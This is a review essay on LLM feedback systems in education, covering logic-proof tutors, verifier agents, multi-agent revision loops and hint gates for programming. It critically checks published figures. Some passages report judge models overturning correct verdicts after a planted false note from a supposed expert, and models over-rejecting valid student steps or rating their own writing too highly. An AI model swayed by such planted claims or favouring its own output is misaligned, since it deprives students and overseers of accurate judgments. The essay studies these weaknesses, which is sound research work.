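The first logic study classified each student step as either optimal or wrong. But most proofs can be completed in several ways, and a step can follow from the premises yet make the proof longer than necessary. A tutor should accept such a step and point out the shorter route. In *Confirming Correct, Missing the Rest*, Yasir and colleagues used the same 516 proof states to test whether the same seven models could distinguish optimal steps, valid but suboptimal steps, and incorrect steps. The models nearly always recognised optimal steps but often confused the other two, and on average the Judge did no better than the Tutor.

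### Over-rejection and over-validation

Each problem's graph again provides the answer key. A valid detour follows from the earlier statements but, unlike an optimal step, doesn't bring the conclusion closer. An incorrect step doesn't follow by any rule. The Tutor (which the follow-up calls the Peer), the Teacher and the Judge each labelled the simulated student's step and wrote a comment on it.

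Over-rejection is the share of valid detours that an agent labels incorrect, and over-validation is the share of incorrect steps that it labels valid. They resemble a verifier's false alarms and misses, but they measure judgments of the student's step rather than of another agent's comment. Over-rejection discourages sound reasoning, and over-validation teaches the student a rule that doesn't exist.

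The table also gives F1 scores. An agent's F1 for a label is high only if the agent finds most of the steps that deserve the label and is usually right when it applies the label. All figures are percentages, and each group of three is for the Tutor, the Teacher and the Judge, in that order.

| Model | F1 on valid detours | F1 on incorrect steps | Over-rejection | Over-validation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
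| GPT-4.1 | 55 / 57 / 49 | 42 / 40 / 41 | 38.6 | 28.7 |
| o3 | 48 / 55 / 45 | 38 / 40 / 40 | 40.5 | 30.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70 / 73 / 72 | 9 / 4 / 8 | 12.8 | 70.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74 / 76 / 74 | 9 / 12 / 19 | 17.1 | 68.6 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 58 / 42 / 54 | 11 / 7 / 12 | 54.7 | 28.3 |
| Mistral Large | 58 / 47 / 52 | 15 / 9 / 12 | 26.3 | 54.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 / 0 / 17 | 48 / 55 / 45 | 91.1 | 6.5 |

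F1 was between 94% and 99% on optimal steps, but these steps were easy to judge because every agent had the formula for the optimal step in its prompt and only had to notice that the student's formula matched.

An agent that couldn't tell detours from errors would reject both at the same rate. Llama came close, rejecting 91% of valid detours and at most 94% of incorrect steps, so it scored well on incorrect steps mainly by rejecting almost everything that differed from the supplied answer. Gemini and DeepSeek were lenient with both. GPT-4.1 separated them best, rejecting 39% of detours and up to 71% of incorrect steps, although its F1 on detours was lower than Gemini's and DeepSeek's.

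The over-validation rates of about 70% may be based on very few steps. Gemini accepted 71% of its incorrect steps, so it caught at most 29%. With that catch rate, an F1 below 10% means that it rejected at least 15 sound steps for every incorrect one it caught. But only about 245 of Gemini's steps weren't optimal, and it rejected 13% of the valid ones, or about 30. It therefore caught at most about two incorrect steps, out of fewer than ten. If Gemini labelled some incorrect steps optimal, there could be more incorrect steps, but no more than a few dozen. Elsewhere the paper counts 1,619 incorrect steps across the seven models, which is hard to reconcile with these rates. Gemini and DeepSeek probably were lenient, but the 70% figure is too unreliable to use in a break-even calculation.

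### What the feedback condition changed

Yasir and colleagues report that the choice of model explains more than 95% of the variance in classification performance, and the choice between Tutor, Teacher and Judge less than 1%. The split is almost the same for the F1 scores for valid detours in the table, at 95% and 0.2%. The remaining 5% comes from gains with some models and losses with others, which mostly cancel out. Compared with the Teacher, the Judge gained 17 points on valid detours with Llama and 12 with Qwen, but lost 10 with o3 and 8 with GPT-4.1. Llama is an outlier, and without it the choice of model explains 87% of the variance in these scores.

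"Choice of model" covers more than skill at judging, because each model judged only the steps it had produced as the student. A model that has just made a mistake may well accept it when judging. And if strong models make errors that are harder to spot, as Zhou and colleagues found in mathematics, Gemini and DeepSeek had the harder task.

The follow-up attributes the failures to "architectural rather than informational limits". The experiment can't show this, because the extra information explained only how to derive the optimal step. To recognise a detour, the Teacher and the Judge needed information on whether the student's own step follows from the earlier statements, and no condition provided it.

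The supplied solution may have made over-rejection worse. The Teacher and the Judge are prompted to compare the student's response with that solution, which a valid detour never matches. An agent must then decide whether the difference is an error, which takes more work. Over-rejection was highest within two steps of the conclusion. The rejected detours were also simpler on average than the accepted ones, with complexity scores of 3.0 and 3.6, so difficulty doesn't seem to be the reason, although this difference wasn't statistically significant. Even the Tutor had the optimal formula, so the study didn't test how agents treat detours without a reference.

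*LLMs cannot spot math errors* (Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar, 2025) tested whether six models from 2024 could find the first wrong step in a worked solution. A correct reference solution helped, and it helped more when it followed the student's approach. On the harder of two problem sets, Llama 3.1 405B found the step 24% of the time when given only the problem and the student's solution, and 40% when also given a reference solution. It reached 48% when it first used the reference to correct the student's solution and then compared the two versions. GPT-4o's scores under the same three conditions were 39%, 44% and 49%.

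Being able to solve a problem made little difference to finding the errors in a student's solution. Qwen2.5-72B-Math solved 83% of the easier problems, but its success at finding errors in them fell from 45% to 30% with the reference and to 19% with its own corrected version. In its corrections, it often left the student's mistake in place and added new errors later to reach the right final answer. Every solution in these tests contained a mistake, so Srivatsa and colleagues measured how often models missed or misplaced errors, but not how often they rejected correct work. Their result still suggests that a better reference for the logic agents would be a proof that continues from the student's step, which the graph could supply whenever that step is valid.

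### The double-negation exchange

In one exchange from the follow-up, the student starts from "not (not G and B)" and applies Double Negation, which cancels two negations in a row, to get "G and B". But the outer "not" applies to everything in the brackets, so the two negations don't cancel. If G is true and B is false, the premise is true and "G and B" is false.

The Tutor praised the use of double negation and suggested working with the two new statements. The Judge had the correct derivation, which uses De Morgan's Law to turn the premise into "not not G, or not B". It called the student's move "a good attempt" and recommended De Morgan's Law before double negation. This advice is sound, because double negation applies to "not not G" afterwards, but the Judge didn't tell the student that "G and B" doesn't follow. It also named the rule, which its instructions forbid.

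Yasir and colleagues explain this as anchoring, meaning the Judge starts from the Tutor's view of the step and adjusts it too little. Their other example is the Simplification exchange from the first study. The new version of the exchange omits the Judge's warning about the rule, which makes the Judge look worse than it was. Even in the original exchange, though, the Judge rejected the Tutor's verdict but kept the Tutor's plan to use Simplification.

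These examples don't prove that the Tutor's comment caused the Judge's mistake. Every agent had instructions to acknowledge what the student got right before addressing errors, so the Judge might have opened with praise anyway. The Teacher, which saw no earlier comment, also approved bad reasoning. In one case, it congratulated a student for calling "if B then not N" the contrapositive of "if not B then not N", when the contrapositive is "if N then B". Testing for anchoring requires giving a judge the same work with and without an earlier verdict.

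*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, sometimes with a note saying that the text was a revision and giving an earlier score, which was in fact chosen at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores with the note, by 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet. In a separate test on company data with human labels, showing the judge an earlier wrong label changed about 10% of its correct judgments to that wrong label and prevented 48% of the corrections it would otherwise have made. Neither asking for step-by-step reasoning nor warning the models to ignore the note reduced the effect on scores.

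Letting the judge check the facts doesn't remove the problem either. In *Grounded but Not Immune*, Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) gave four judge models tools to run code and inspect the results of another agent's work. They then added one false sentence saying that a domain expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The sentence overturned up to 40% of the verdicts that the judge had got right without it. In most of the two Claude models' reversals, the judge investigated, reached the correct conclusion and then deferred to the supposed expert.

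A note from an earlier AI judge had a smaller effect than one from an expert, which is mildly reassuring when one model checks another. But the Judge's prompt in the logic studies calls the Tutor's comment "the Teacher's feedback", which gives it more authority than it deserves. Brown and colleagues also found that on four of five sets of tasks, a false note more easily made a judge reject good work than approve bad work. If the same holds for tutoring, a Tutor's mistaken objection to a valid detour could mislead the Judge more than mistaken praise for an error.

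As a simple precaution, the Judge could label the student's step before it sees the Tutor's comment. The system should then keep that label, because a Judge that can revise it may change a correct label to a wrong one.

### How the Judge can help without diagnosing better

In the first study, GPT-4.1's student did far better after the Judge's comments than after the Tutor's. But in the follow-up, GPT-4.1 labelled steps slightly less well as the Judge than as the Tutor. So better diagnosis, at least as measured by the labels, can't be the main reason for the gain.

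Part of the reason may be how the first study measured success. It counted a student on a valid detour as wrong until they switched to the supplied step, so a Judge could reject every detour without lowering its score. The double-negation comment would probably count as a success too, because a student who applies De Morgan's Law to the premise gets the optimal step, whether or not they understand what was wrong with "G and B".

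The Judge's comments may also be more specific or reveal more of the answer, since the Judge knows the rule and the Tutor doesn't. Revealing more can't be the full explanation, because Yasir and colleagues found in the first study that the Teacher revealed answers the most, yet with the weaker models the student did better after the Judge's comments than after the Teacher's. Specificity is more plausible. In the follow-up, two raters scored 100 comments from each condition, and the Tutor came last on every measure, including whether the comment identified the student's error. A Tutor and a Judge can both label a step incorrect while only the Judge explains which rule the student misused.

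The published figures don't show how much of the gain came from detours. Sorting the first study's gains by whether the student had started with a detour or an error would show this, probably without new model calls. The figures also don't separate the effect of specific hints from that of revealing ones. To test this, a student could receive only the name of the correct rule. If that worked as well as the Judge's full comment, naming the rule would account for most of the comment's benefit.

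GPT-4.1 and o3 were the best at telling detours from errors, and they also gained the most when the Judge replaced the Tutor. This fits the idea that a Judge needs some diagnostic skill to be useful, even if the role doesn't improve that skill. But Llama gained 15 points with almost no ability to tell detours from errors, which we would expect if the scoring rewards blanket objections.

### An independent source of truth

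Yasir and colleagues suggest using the graph to classify the step and the language model to write the comment. They haven't built this system, but classifying the step is not difficult in formal logic. *A Computational Toolkit for Engagement and Scalable Assessment* (2026) describes Logicat, a program for a large logic course that checks whether each line of a proof follows from the cited rule and the earlier lines. It accepts a valid detour because it doesn't compare the proof with a model solution, and it rejects "G and B" by Double Negation regardless of any praise the step received. Logicat doesn't assess whether a valid step is useful, so a tutor would still need the graph to measure the distance to the conclusion and something else to write the hint.

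Proofs in ordinary English are harder to check because they must be translated before a program can verify them. *LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o-mini to translate proofs about arithmetic, step by step, into Lean, a language in which a computer can verify proofs. If Lean reports an error, the system treats the step as the student's mistake. It then searches for a next step that leads to a complete proof, and passes that step and the error message to a model that writes the feedback. The baseline was the same model given only the student's proof.

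Human raters and GPT-4 both scored the feedback on 21 incorrect proofs. The table shows their average scores for accuracy, from 1 to 5.

| Part of the feedback | Humans: baseline | Humans: LeanTutor | GPT-4: baseline | GPT-4: LeanTutor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the error | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| Hint or question | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Next step | 2.8 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.9 |

According to the human raters, the proof checker improved the system's advice on what to do next, which is repair in the rewriter formula, but not its explanations of what was wrong. This makes sense because the advice came from a search that Lean had verified.

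GPT-4 preferred the baseline on all three. Patel and colleagues set its scores aside because they differed from the human scores. Deciding this in advance would have been better, but the human scores are probably more reliable. GPT-4 gave the baseline's next steps 4.3 for accuracy, while the humans gave them 2.8, so GPT-4 seems to have accepted many wrong suggestions, much as the lenient models accepted wrong proof steps. A team relying on GPT-4 alone would have concluded that the proof checker made the feedback worse.

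The human evidence is thin, though. Only one person rated each proof, and the researchers had made the incorrect proofs by deleting a step from correct ones. They also tested the feedback only on proofs the system translated successfully, which included 44 of the 146 incorrect proofs (30%). A stronger model would probably do better, but the results don't show what happens to students when the translation fails.

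In 51% of the steps it got wrong, the translator also copied a line from the instructor's reference proof instead of translating what the student had written. Lean then checks a step the student never took, so it may miss a real mistake or report an error in a correct proof.

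## Written answers: verifiers that work from a list of known faults

Software can't check a middle-school student's explanation of why dye spreads faster in hot water the way it can check a line of formal logic. For written answers, developers have instead listed the faults that AI feedback tends to have and given the list to a verifier agent. The verifier removes most of these faults, but it's much less clear whether the feedback improves overall, because the studies mostly measure success by counting the same faults.

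### Removing undeserved praise

Guo, Latif and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration in *Using Generative AI and Multi-Agents to Provide Automatic Feedback*, which tested a system called AutoFeedback on 240 answers from middle-school students. In the question, a girl cools one dish of water, heats another, leaves a third at room temperature, and drops a red-coated chocolate candy into each. A proficient answer had to state, in a meaningful sentence, that water and dye particles move faster when the water is hotter. Any other answer counted as "Beginning". The researchers drew 120 answers at each level from 845 that people had already scored.

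GPT-4o served as both teacher and verifier. The teacher agent wrote a comment that covered the aim of the task, the answer's strengths, areas for improvement and suggestions for further learning. The verifier agent received the question, the scoring rules, the student's answer and the comment, along with descriptions of two faults, over-praise and over-inference. Over-praise is encouragement that the student's work doesn't justify. Over-inference is a claim about the student that the answer doesn't support, such as crediting them with an idea they never mentioned. If the verifier found neither fault, it was told to reply that the feedback was good enough, so unlike the Judge in the logic studies, it could leave a good comment unchanged. Otherwise it rewrote the comment.

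One student typed only "erljhfgefb,jkh". The teacher agent praised the student for trying and added, "You're on the right path to understanding these concepts." The verifier objected that the answer was gibberish, so the praise was undeserved. Its revised feedback told the student that the submission "indicates that you were present to complete the task" and that there is "room for significant improvement".

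The verifier correctly flagged the comment, but its rewrite is mediocre. The new comment still treats random typing as a weak scientific explanation and advises the student to keep practicing. A teacher would probably ask what went wrong and invite another try. The verifier's prompt also gives "You're on the right path" as an example of over-praise, which made the fault easier to detect.

The table shows how many of the 240 comments had each fault.

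| Fault | Teacher agent alone | After the verifier | Net reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-praise | 37 | 3 | 92% |
| Over-inference | 68 | 17 | 75% |
| Both in the same comment | 23 | 2 | 91% |

Guo and colleagues report the 68 cases of over-inference as 27.2% of the comments, but 68 of 240 is 28.3%. The count is probably right, because their significance test gives the published result only with 68 of 240. The 27.2% figure would be correct for 68 of 250.

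If the first two rows include the comments with both faults, the number of comments with at least one fault fell from 82 before the check to 18 after it, and the share free of both faults rose from 66% to 92.5%. Because a third of the comments were faulty before the check, a rewriter had many to repair and relatively few good ones to spoil.

### What the fault counts leave out

The verifier could have scored even better by deleting everything positive, because a comment that doesn't praise the student or credit them with anything can't over-praise or over-infer. Half of the students had given proficient answers and deserved some praise, but Guo and colleagues didn't count how many of them lost that praise.

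One of their examples suggests that this can happen. A student wrote that the red particle doesn't dissolve much in cold water, dissolves "a fair amount" at room temperature, and almost fully dissolves in hot water. The first comment said that the student "did a good job of describing the observable differences", which was true. It also said that the student understood how thermal energy affects particle movement, which the answer didn't show. The verifier caught the second claim, but its new version says only that the response "describes the observable differences", so the deserved compliment was lost too. In the results, this counts as a success on both faults.

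Another revision may have given away the answer. The student had written "this shows how it dissolves", and the new comment tells them to explain that particles "move faster when heated and slower when cooled", which is almost exactly what the scoring rules require. The verifier's prompt omitted the teacher agent's instruction not to reveal the answer. Guo and colleagues published only part of the original comment, so it may have revealed the answer too. Either way, the fault counts would not include this problem.

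A fair test would score the feedback on qualities that the verifier might damage as well as on the faults it was told to find. Raters could check whether the verifier kept deserved praise, whether the science was right, and whether the comment revealed the answer. They could also count how many fault-free comments the verifier rewrote, which would give its false-alarm rate, and how many of those got worse. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier sometimes misjudged comments and sometimes detected a fault without fully fixing it, but they don't report how often.

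The ratings were checked fairly lightly. Two researchers in science education separately coded 30% of the cases and reached full agreement after discussing them, and then one of them coded the rest. Agreement after discussion doesn't show how often they disagreed at first. Guo and colleagues also don't say whether the raters knew which system had produced each comment. The reductions are too large for a few coding errors to reverse, but a rater who expected the second version to be better could have made them look larger.

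The choice of baseline is a bigger problem. The teacher agent never saw the list of faults, and its instructions were to be encouraging and show where the student did well. That is hard to do honestly for an answer like "erljhfgefb,jkh". The comparison therefore mixes the effect of a second check with the effect of better instructions, much as comparing the Judge with the Tutor mixed checking with extra information. It lacks a baseline in which a single agent is given definitions of over-praise and over-inference and instructed to avoid both. Adding a paragraph of such instructions might have prevented many of the faults.

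### A loop that scores its own revisions

Bulut and Walsh (2026), in *A Multi-Agent System for Feedback Quality Assurance*, compared their system with a single agent doing the same job. They used feedback from a test of professional skills that 841 students had taken. Acuity Insights, which makes the test, describes what appears to be the same feedback in its *Professional Skills Development Manual* (2026). Students type short answers about everyday dilemmas, such as two friends disagreeing over how to run a group project. GPT-5 mini then writes feedback on the answers and combines it into four summaries of each student's strengths and weaknesses.

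The list for this feedback has six criteria: language quality, factual accuracy, personalization, useful suggestions, a balanced tone, and the use of "you" to address the student. Seven specialized agents evaluate each comment, revise whatever falls short, and evaluate it again. If a comment still fails after three rounds, the system sends it to a person.

The seven-agent system sent 1.0% of comments to a person, and the single agent sent 68.0%. Nearly all of this difference appears to come from one criterion, second-person wording, on which 32.1% of the single agent's comments passed, compared with 100% for the seven agents. The 67.9% that failed is almost exactly the share that the single agent sent to a person, and it performed comparably on the other five criteria. Bulut and Walsh nevertheless take the difference as evidence for dividing the work among specialized agents.

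Second-person wording is also about the easiest quality on the list to check, since a few lines of code can search a comment for "you" and "your". If the single agent failed because its prompt was unclear about this wording, one more sentence in the prompt might have removed most of the difference.

The failure is also odd because the feedback summaries seem to have been nearly perfect before revision. Acuity Insights reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the unrevised summaries between 5.82 and 5.91 out of 6 on average, depending on the prompt. If each criterion is worth one point, an average of 5.82 means at most 18% of the summaries failed any one criterion. Yet 68% failed on second-person wording in the single-agent test. Assuming these were the same summaries, the single agent either changed "you" to something like "the student" or misjudged wording that was already right.

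The seven-agent system reached an average of 5.99 out of 6. This score appears to come from the system's own evaluators, which also decided when to stop revising, and that stopping rule partly accounts for a high final score. If an evaluator overlooks a certain fault 20% of the time, each evaluation is independent, and the revisions change nothing, it will have approved about half of the faulty comments after three evaluations (1 − 0.8³ = 49%). In practice, revisions do change the comments, and a model's repeated judgments are not independent. But the final score doesn't show whether the comments improved or the evaluators eventually missed their faults. Even if the score is accurate, the improvement over 5.82 is only 0.17 points.

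A model may also overrate its own writing. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (Chen, Haldar and colleagues, 2026) compared comments by OpenAI's o1 with those of nine teaching assistants on students' explanations of short programs. Three researchers scored o1's comments higher on average than the assistants'. But when a language model did the scoring, it rated its own comments higher than the researchers had. If the seven-agent system has the same bias, 5.99 is too high.

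Bulut and Walsh's stress test is more informative because they knew in advance which comments were faulty. They distorted 180 comments to violate particular criteria. The system's detection rate ranged from 80% (useful suggestions) to 100% (second-person wording). It corrected every violation it detected and raised no false alarms. With no false alarms, the break-even point in the rewriter formula is 100%, so this verifier would help however good the teacher agent was.

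The real rates are probably less favourable. If the 180 comments were divided evenly among the criteria, each had only 30, and a test that small could easily miss a low false-alarm rate. Faults that researchers plant also tend to be more obvious than those a model makes. A planted violation might remove every suggestion from a comment, whereas a real comment is more likely to contain a suggestion that sounds useful but isn't.

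Human experts who reviewed the flagged and revised comments largely agreed with the system, but they thought some of its language corrections, especially to punctuation, would do little to help students understand the comments. Under a pass-or-fail criterion, fixing a comma counts as much as removing an invented quotation. A verifier can therefore detect and repair faults accurately without helping students much.

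### Adding whatever the list requires

A list can also name qualities that every comment should have. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *From First Draft to Final Insight*, tested this approach on 208 quiz answers from a graduate course on designing online learning. They had GPT-4o comment on each answer with six prompts, which gave 1,248 comments. A second GPT-4o agent scored each comment against a list of qualities, and a third rewrote it using suggestions based on those scores.

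The list included four things a comment should contain: a criticism, a strength, advice the student could act on, and encouragement to take charge of their own learning. On average, 28% of the first comments contained all four, compared with 98% of the rewritten ones. The rewritten comments were also more often right about whether the student's answer was correct. This accuracy rose most, from 82% to 95%, for the prompt that started lowest. For the prompt that started highest, it rose from 93% to 97%, which was not statistically significant.

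Cao and colleagues also compared the evaluating agent's scores with those of two research assistants. The scores matched on 99% of comments for inviting dialogue, 98% for advice the student could act on, and 97% for strengths. Agreement was lower on whether students could use the comment (75%) and whether it promoted independence (71%). Usability was also among the qualities that still averaged below 2.7 out of 3 after the rewrite. An evaluator that often misjudges a quality will give poor suggestions for improving it.

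The scores before and after the rewrite are not quite comparable, because the assistants coded the first comments themselves but only checked GPT-4o's scores for the rewritten ones. Someone checking a score may accept one they wouldn't have given.

This experiment includes something close to the baseline that AutoFeedback lacked. Two of the six prompts gave the teacher agent the educational framework that the researchers took much of the list from. With the simpler of these two prompts and no second agent, all 208 comments contained advice and encouragement, and they averaged 2.99 out of 3 for inviting dialogue, so a second agent could improve these qualities very little. But only 22% of the comments contained a criticism, and the rewrite raised this to at least 99%. So telling the teacher agent what to include isn't always enough, and checking the result can help.

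It's less clear that every comment should contain a criticism. Cao and colleagues noticed that the model's feedback often treated the student's answer as incomplete, whether or not it was. A list that requires a criticism every time rewards this habit. The list also requires the comment to name a strength, even when the answer has none. AutoFeedback's verifier might delete that strength as over-praise, while Cao and colleagues' system would put it back, and each edit would count as an improvement under the rules of the system that made it.

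### A validator compared with experienced teachers

*CODE-GEN* (Duan, Nwanganga and Wang, 2026) compared each of a verifier's judgments with a human expert's. GPT-4.1 writes multiple-choice questions about Python programs, each with four options and an explanation of why each option is right or wrong. The explanations are feedback written in advance, so they don't respond to a particular student's work. The verifier, GPT-5-mini, assesses seven aspects of each question and can use a calculator and run the code. Six people with extensive experience teaching programming then reviewed 288 questions and agreed or disagreed with each of the verifier's assessments.

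Duan and colleagues conclude that automated checking is reliable for explicit criteria, such as clear wording and valid code, and weaker where it requires teaching judgment. They base this mainly on a "success rate", the share of items that the verifier approved and the expert also considered good. It was 98% for clear wording and 80% for the quality of the wrong options. But a verifier that approved everything would also score high if GPT-4.1 rarely made mistakes.

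The table shows how many of the faulty items the verifier caught, which we need to know to judge what it contributed. We calculated these counts from the published percentages. The last two rows are approximate because they also depend on the experts' average rates of agreement with the verifier.

| Aspect of the question | Faulty items | Faulty items caught | Good items rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
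| Clear wording | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Valid code | 9 | 0 | 4 |
| Fit with the learning objective | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Marked answer is correct | 12 | 8 | 11 |
| Explanation of the correct answer | 15 | 9 | 7 |
| Quality of the wrong options | 53 | 8 | 5 |
| Explanation of the wrong options | 37 | 10 | 3 |

The verifier caught none of the 16 faults in the first three rows, but that is too few faults to show that it can't detect them. The high success rates in those rows show that GPT-4.1 writes clear, relevant questions, but they are almost no evidence of how well the verifier works. The result for code is the most surprising, since the verifier could run the programs. But "valid code" also meant that the program was a suitable illustration of the concept, so some of the nine faults may have been poor examples that ran correctly.

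The verifier was best at judging whether the marked answer was correct, which it could often check by running the code. It caught 8 of the 12 incorrect marked answers but also rejected 11 correct ones. Discarding the questions it rejected on this aspect alone would raise the share with a correct marked answer from 95.8% to 98.5%. Doing the same for the wrong options, which had the most faults, would raise the share of good items only from about 82% to 84%.

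The experts' remarks help explain why. On a question about removing items from a Python list, the verifier approved wrong options that an expert called "obviously wrong". The expert suggested others that would catch students who confuse an item's position with its value. A teacher can't learn what students misunderstand from a wrong option that nobody would choose. But this fault isn't visible in the question itself, and noticing it requires knowing which mistakes beginners make. The verifier also approved an explanation of a loop that left out why the loop runs again after printing "stop", which is probably the part that a confused student needs.

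The false alarms were a different kind of error. In one case, the correct answer was the number 2, which was listed as the first option. The verifier worked out the answer correctly but then confused the number 2 with the second option and concluded that the question had the wrong answer marked. In other cases, it approved the item in its written analysis but rejected it in its final verdict. A clearer format for the options might prevent the first mistake, and asking for the verdict again might catch some of the contradictory verdicts, but neither would help the verifier recognise a poor explanation.

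The experts may also have missed some faults. They saw the verifier's assessment alongside each question and had to write a reason only when they disagreed, which made agreeing easier. Because each expert reviewed different questions, the experiment doesn't show how often two experts would disagree. This gap matters most for the wrong options, where experienced teachers could reasonably differ.

CODE-GEN doesn't yet use the verifier's objections to revise the questions, because Duan and colleagues wanted to test the verifier before relying on it for repeated revision. They now suggest revising selectively. The counts support this for the marked answers, as long as something double-checks the 11 false alarms. For the wrong options, revision would leave about 45 of the 53 faulty items unchanged, because the verifier had approved them.

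### Why narrow faults are easier to check

A verifier can detect over-inference by comparing the comment with the student's answer, both of which it has. Second-person wording is even easier to detect because the verifier needs only the comment. Whether a suggestion will help a student depends on what the student already understands and what beginners usually find difficult, and that information may not be in either text.

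In *REFINE*, Fawzi, Neshaei and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of judgment within one list. Their system comments on proofs in an undergraduate mathematics course, and a verifier checks each part of the comment. For some parts, the verifier judges separately whether the comment covers the point and whether it is correct. On a sample of 25 comments, its judgments matched the experts' perfectly on clarity, coverage and praise. Agreement was lowest, though still fairly good, on whether the suggested next step was correct, averaging 0.77 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Two experts agreed with each other at 0.92 or better on every item, so the next steps weren't especially ambiguous.

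Narrow faults are also usually easier to repair. A verifier can remove undeserved praise by deleting a sentence, but to replace bad advice it has to work out what good advice would be, which the teacher agent failed to do. The Judge had this difficulty in the Simplification exchange. A system that can't produce better advice can still withhold the bad advice, as some programming tutors do.

Fawzi and colleagues limit the damage from rewriting by sending back only the parts of a comment that failed, each with an explanation of what was wrong. The teacher agent revises those parts and keeps the rest. This wouldn't have saved the deserved compliment that AutoFeedback removed, because the compliment was in the same section as the false claim.

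Developers can try to make a subjective criterion easier to check, but the new criterion may measure less than the old one. In *Dean of LLM Tutors* (2025), one item on the verifier's list is whether feedback aligns with the assignment's goals. The prompt awards 0, 1 or 2 points according to how clearly the comments refer to those goals. A model can probably apply this rule consistently, but a comment can mention the right goal and still give advice that leads the student away from it.

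A second model is least necessary for the faults that are easiest to check. A short program can look for "you", and a better first prompt can ask for advice and encouragement. A second model could help more with faults such as over-inference, which a simple program can't detect because that requires comparing meanings. Even for these faults, no one has shown that a second model does better than a teacher agent with the same list.

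When Fawzi and colleagues used REFINE in a class of 39 students, it had to respond quickly, so they allowed only one round of revision. The verifier checked only whether the comment diagnosed the student's work correctly and gave the right next step. They dropped the checks on clarity, coverage and praise. The verifier had matched the experts perfectly on those, but a wrong diagnosis or next step would do a student more harm.

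## Programming hints and peer reviews: withholding feedback that fails a test

Before delivering a comment on a program, a system can measure whether the comment helps someone repair the program, because the program either passes its tests or fails them. Scientific peer review has no such test, so a system that screens comments on reviews has to rely on language models to evaluate them.

### Ten simulated students

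*Automating Human Tutor-Style Programming Feedback* (Phung, Pădurean and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that tests hints for faulty Python programs and withholds those that fail. GPT-4 acts as the teacher agent and the weaker GPT-3.5 as the student. Both models are long out of date, but the test works because of the difference in ability between them, which matters for newer models too.

The system first runs the student's program and records a test that it fails. GPT-4 then tries ten times to repair the program, and of the repairs that pass every test, the system keeps the one closest to the student's code. GPT-4 uses the failing test and the repaired program to write a detailed explanation of the bug and a one-sentence hint, which is the only part the student would see.

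GPT-3.5 now tries to repair the same program 20 times, ten times with the explanation and ten times without it. A randomness setting makes the attempts differ, so they stand in for ten students. Let n₁ be the number of successful repairs without the explanation and n₂ the number with it. The hint passes when

n₂ ≥ n₁, and either n₂/10 ≥ 0.50 or n₂/10 ≥ n₁/10 + 0.25

To pass, the explanation must not reduce the number of simulated students who succeed. In addition, either at least half of them must succeed with it, or at least three more must succeed with it than without it. The second option allows a useful explanation of a hard bug to pass, where the count might rise from 1 to 4. If the hint fails, the system starts again from the beginning, and after three failures the student gets no hint.

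One hint that passed was for a program meant to recognise palindromes. The student's function reversed the original list of letters instead of a copy, so the program compared the reversed list with itself and classified every word as a palindrome. GPT-4 explained the bug correctly. GPT-3.5 repaired the program in two of ten tries without the explanation and six of ten with it. The hint passed because six is more than two and more than half of the ten tries.

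One rejected hint was for a program that should merge two strings by alternating their letters. When the second string was longer, the program started with the wrong string. GPT-4 instead blamed the way the program cut up the longer string, which had nothing to do with the bug. GPT-3.5 repaired the program eight times without this explanation and never with it, so the hint failed the first condition. The second and third attempts also failed, with 6 and 5 repairs without the explanation and none with it, so the student received no feedback.

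The fall from eight to zero could mean that the explanation misled the simulated students, or that GPT-3.5 rejected the explanation without attempting a repair. GPT-3.5 is prompted to reply "Explanation is bad" and stop if anything in the explanation is wrong or confusing, and such a reply counts as a failed repair. The gate is therefore partly a simulation and partly an ordinary critic. The published counts don't separate refusals from bad repairs, so we don't know which caused the fall.

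The gate tests the explanation, not the hint that the student reads. On basic algorithms, this made little difference to correctness. Without the gate, 82% of the hints were good, 82% of the explanations were correct, and in 80% of cases both were. But the gate can't detect a hint that gives away the answer, because the simulated students never see the hint. When Phung and colleagues gave them the hint instead of the explanation, precision fell on all three sets of programs, probably because a single sentence has too little effect on which programs GPT-3.5 can repair.

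### Better information did more than the gate

The three sets contain 25 programs on basic algorithms, 24 on regular expressions (patterns for searching text) and 30 on data analysis. Two experts rated every hint. A good hint had to be correct, informative and easy to understand, and leave the student some thinking to do. The table shows precision, which is the share of delivered hints that were good. Coverage is 100% unless stated.

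| Arrangement | Basic algorithms | Regular expressions | Data analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the task and the program | 66% | 85% | 78% |
| With a failing test as well | 72% | 85% | 85% |
| With a failing test and a repaired program | 82% | 92% | 93% |
| With both, and the gate | 95% (coverage 76%) | 98% (coverage 88%) | 96% (coverage 73%) |
| Human tutors | 92% | 92% | 92% |

The first three rows involve no verifier. Giving GPT-4 the failing test and the repaired program raised the number of good hints from about 60 to about 70 out of 79, without withholding any. Comparing the fourth row with the first would wrongly count this improvement as part of the verifier's effect.

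Phung and colleagues conclude that their full system reaches the precision of human tutors. But GPT-4 had already reached it on regular expressions and data analysis before any hints were withheld, and it was clearly behind only on basic algorithms. The tutors also wrote a hint for every program. Their precision would probably have risen too if they could have skipped the quarter of programs they found hardest.

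The evidence that the gate raised precision is weaker than the reported significance test suggests. That test sorts programs by both precision and coverage, so the fall in coverage alone could have made the result significant. Of the delivered hints, about 8.5 of 79 were bad without the gate and 2.5 of 62 with it (the halves come from averaging the two raters). If the two groups of hints were independent samples, which they aren't quite, a difference this large would arise by chance roughly one time in seven.

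### Good hints lost for each bad hint stopped

Percentages hide how few hints the gate had to catch. The next table converts the published precision and coverage into numbers of delivered hints.

| Arrangement | Basic algorithms | Regular expressions | Data analysis | All 79 programs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 20.5 good, 4.5 bad | 22 good, 2 bad | 28 good, 2 bad | 70.5 good, 8.5 bad |
| Gate, one attempt | 11 good, 1 bad | 13.5 good, 0.5 bad | 17 good, 1 bad | 41.5 good, 2.5 bad |
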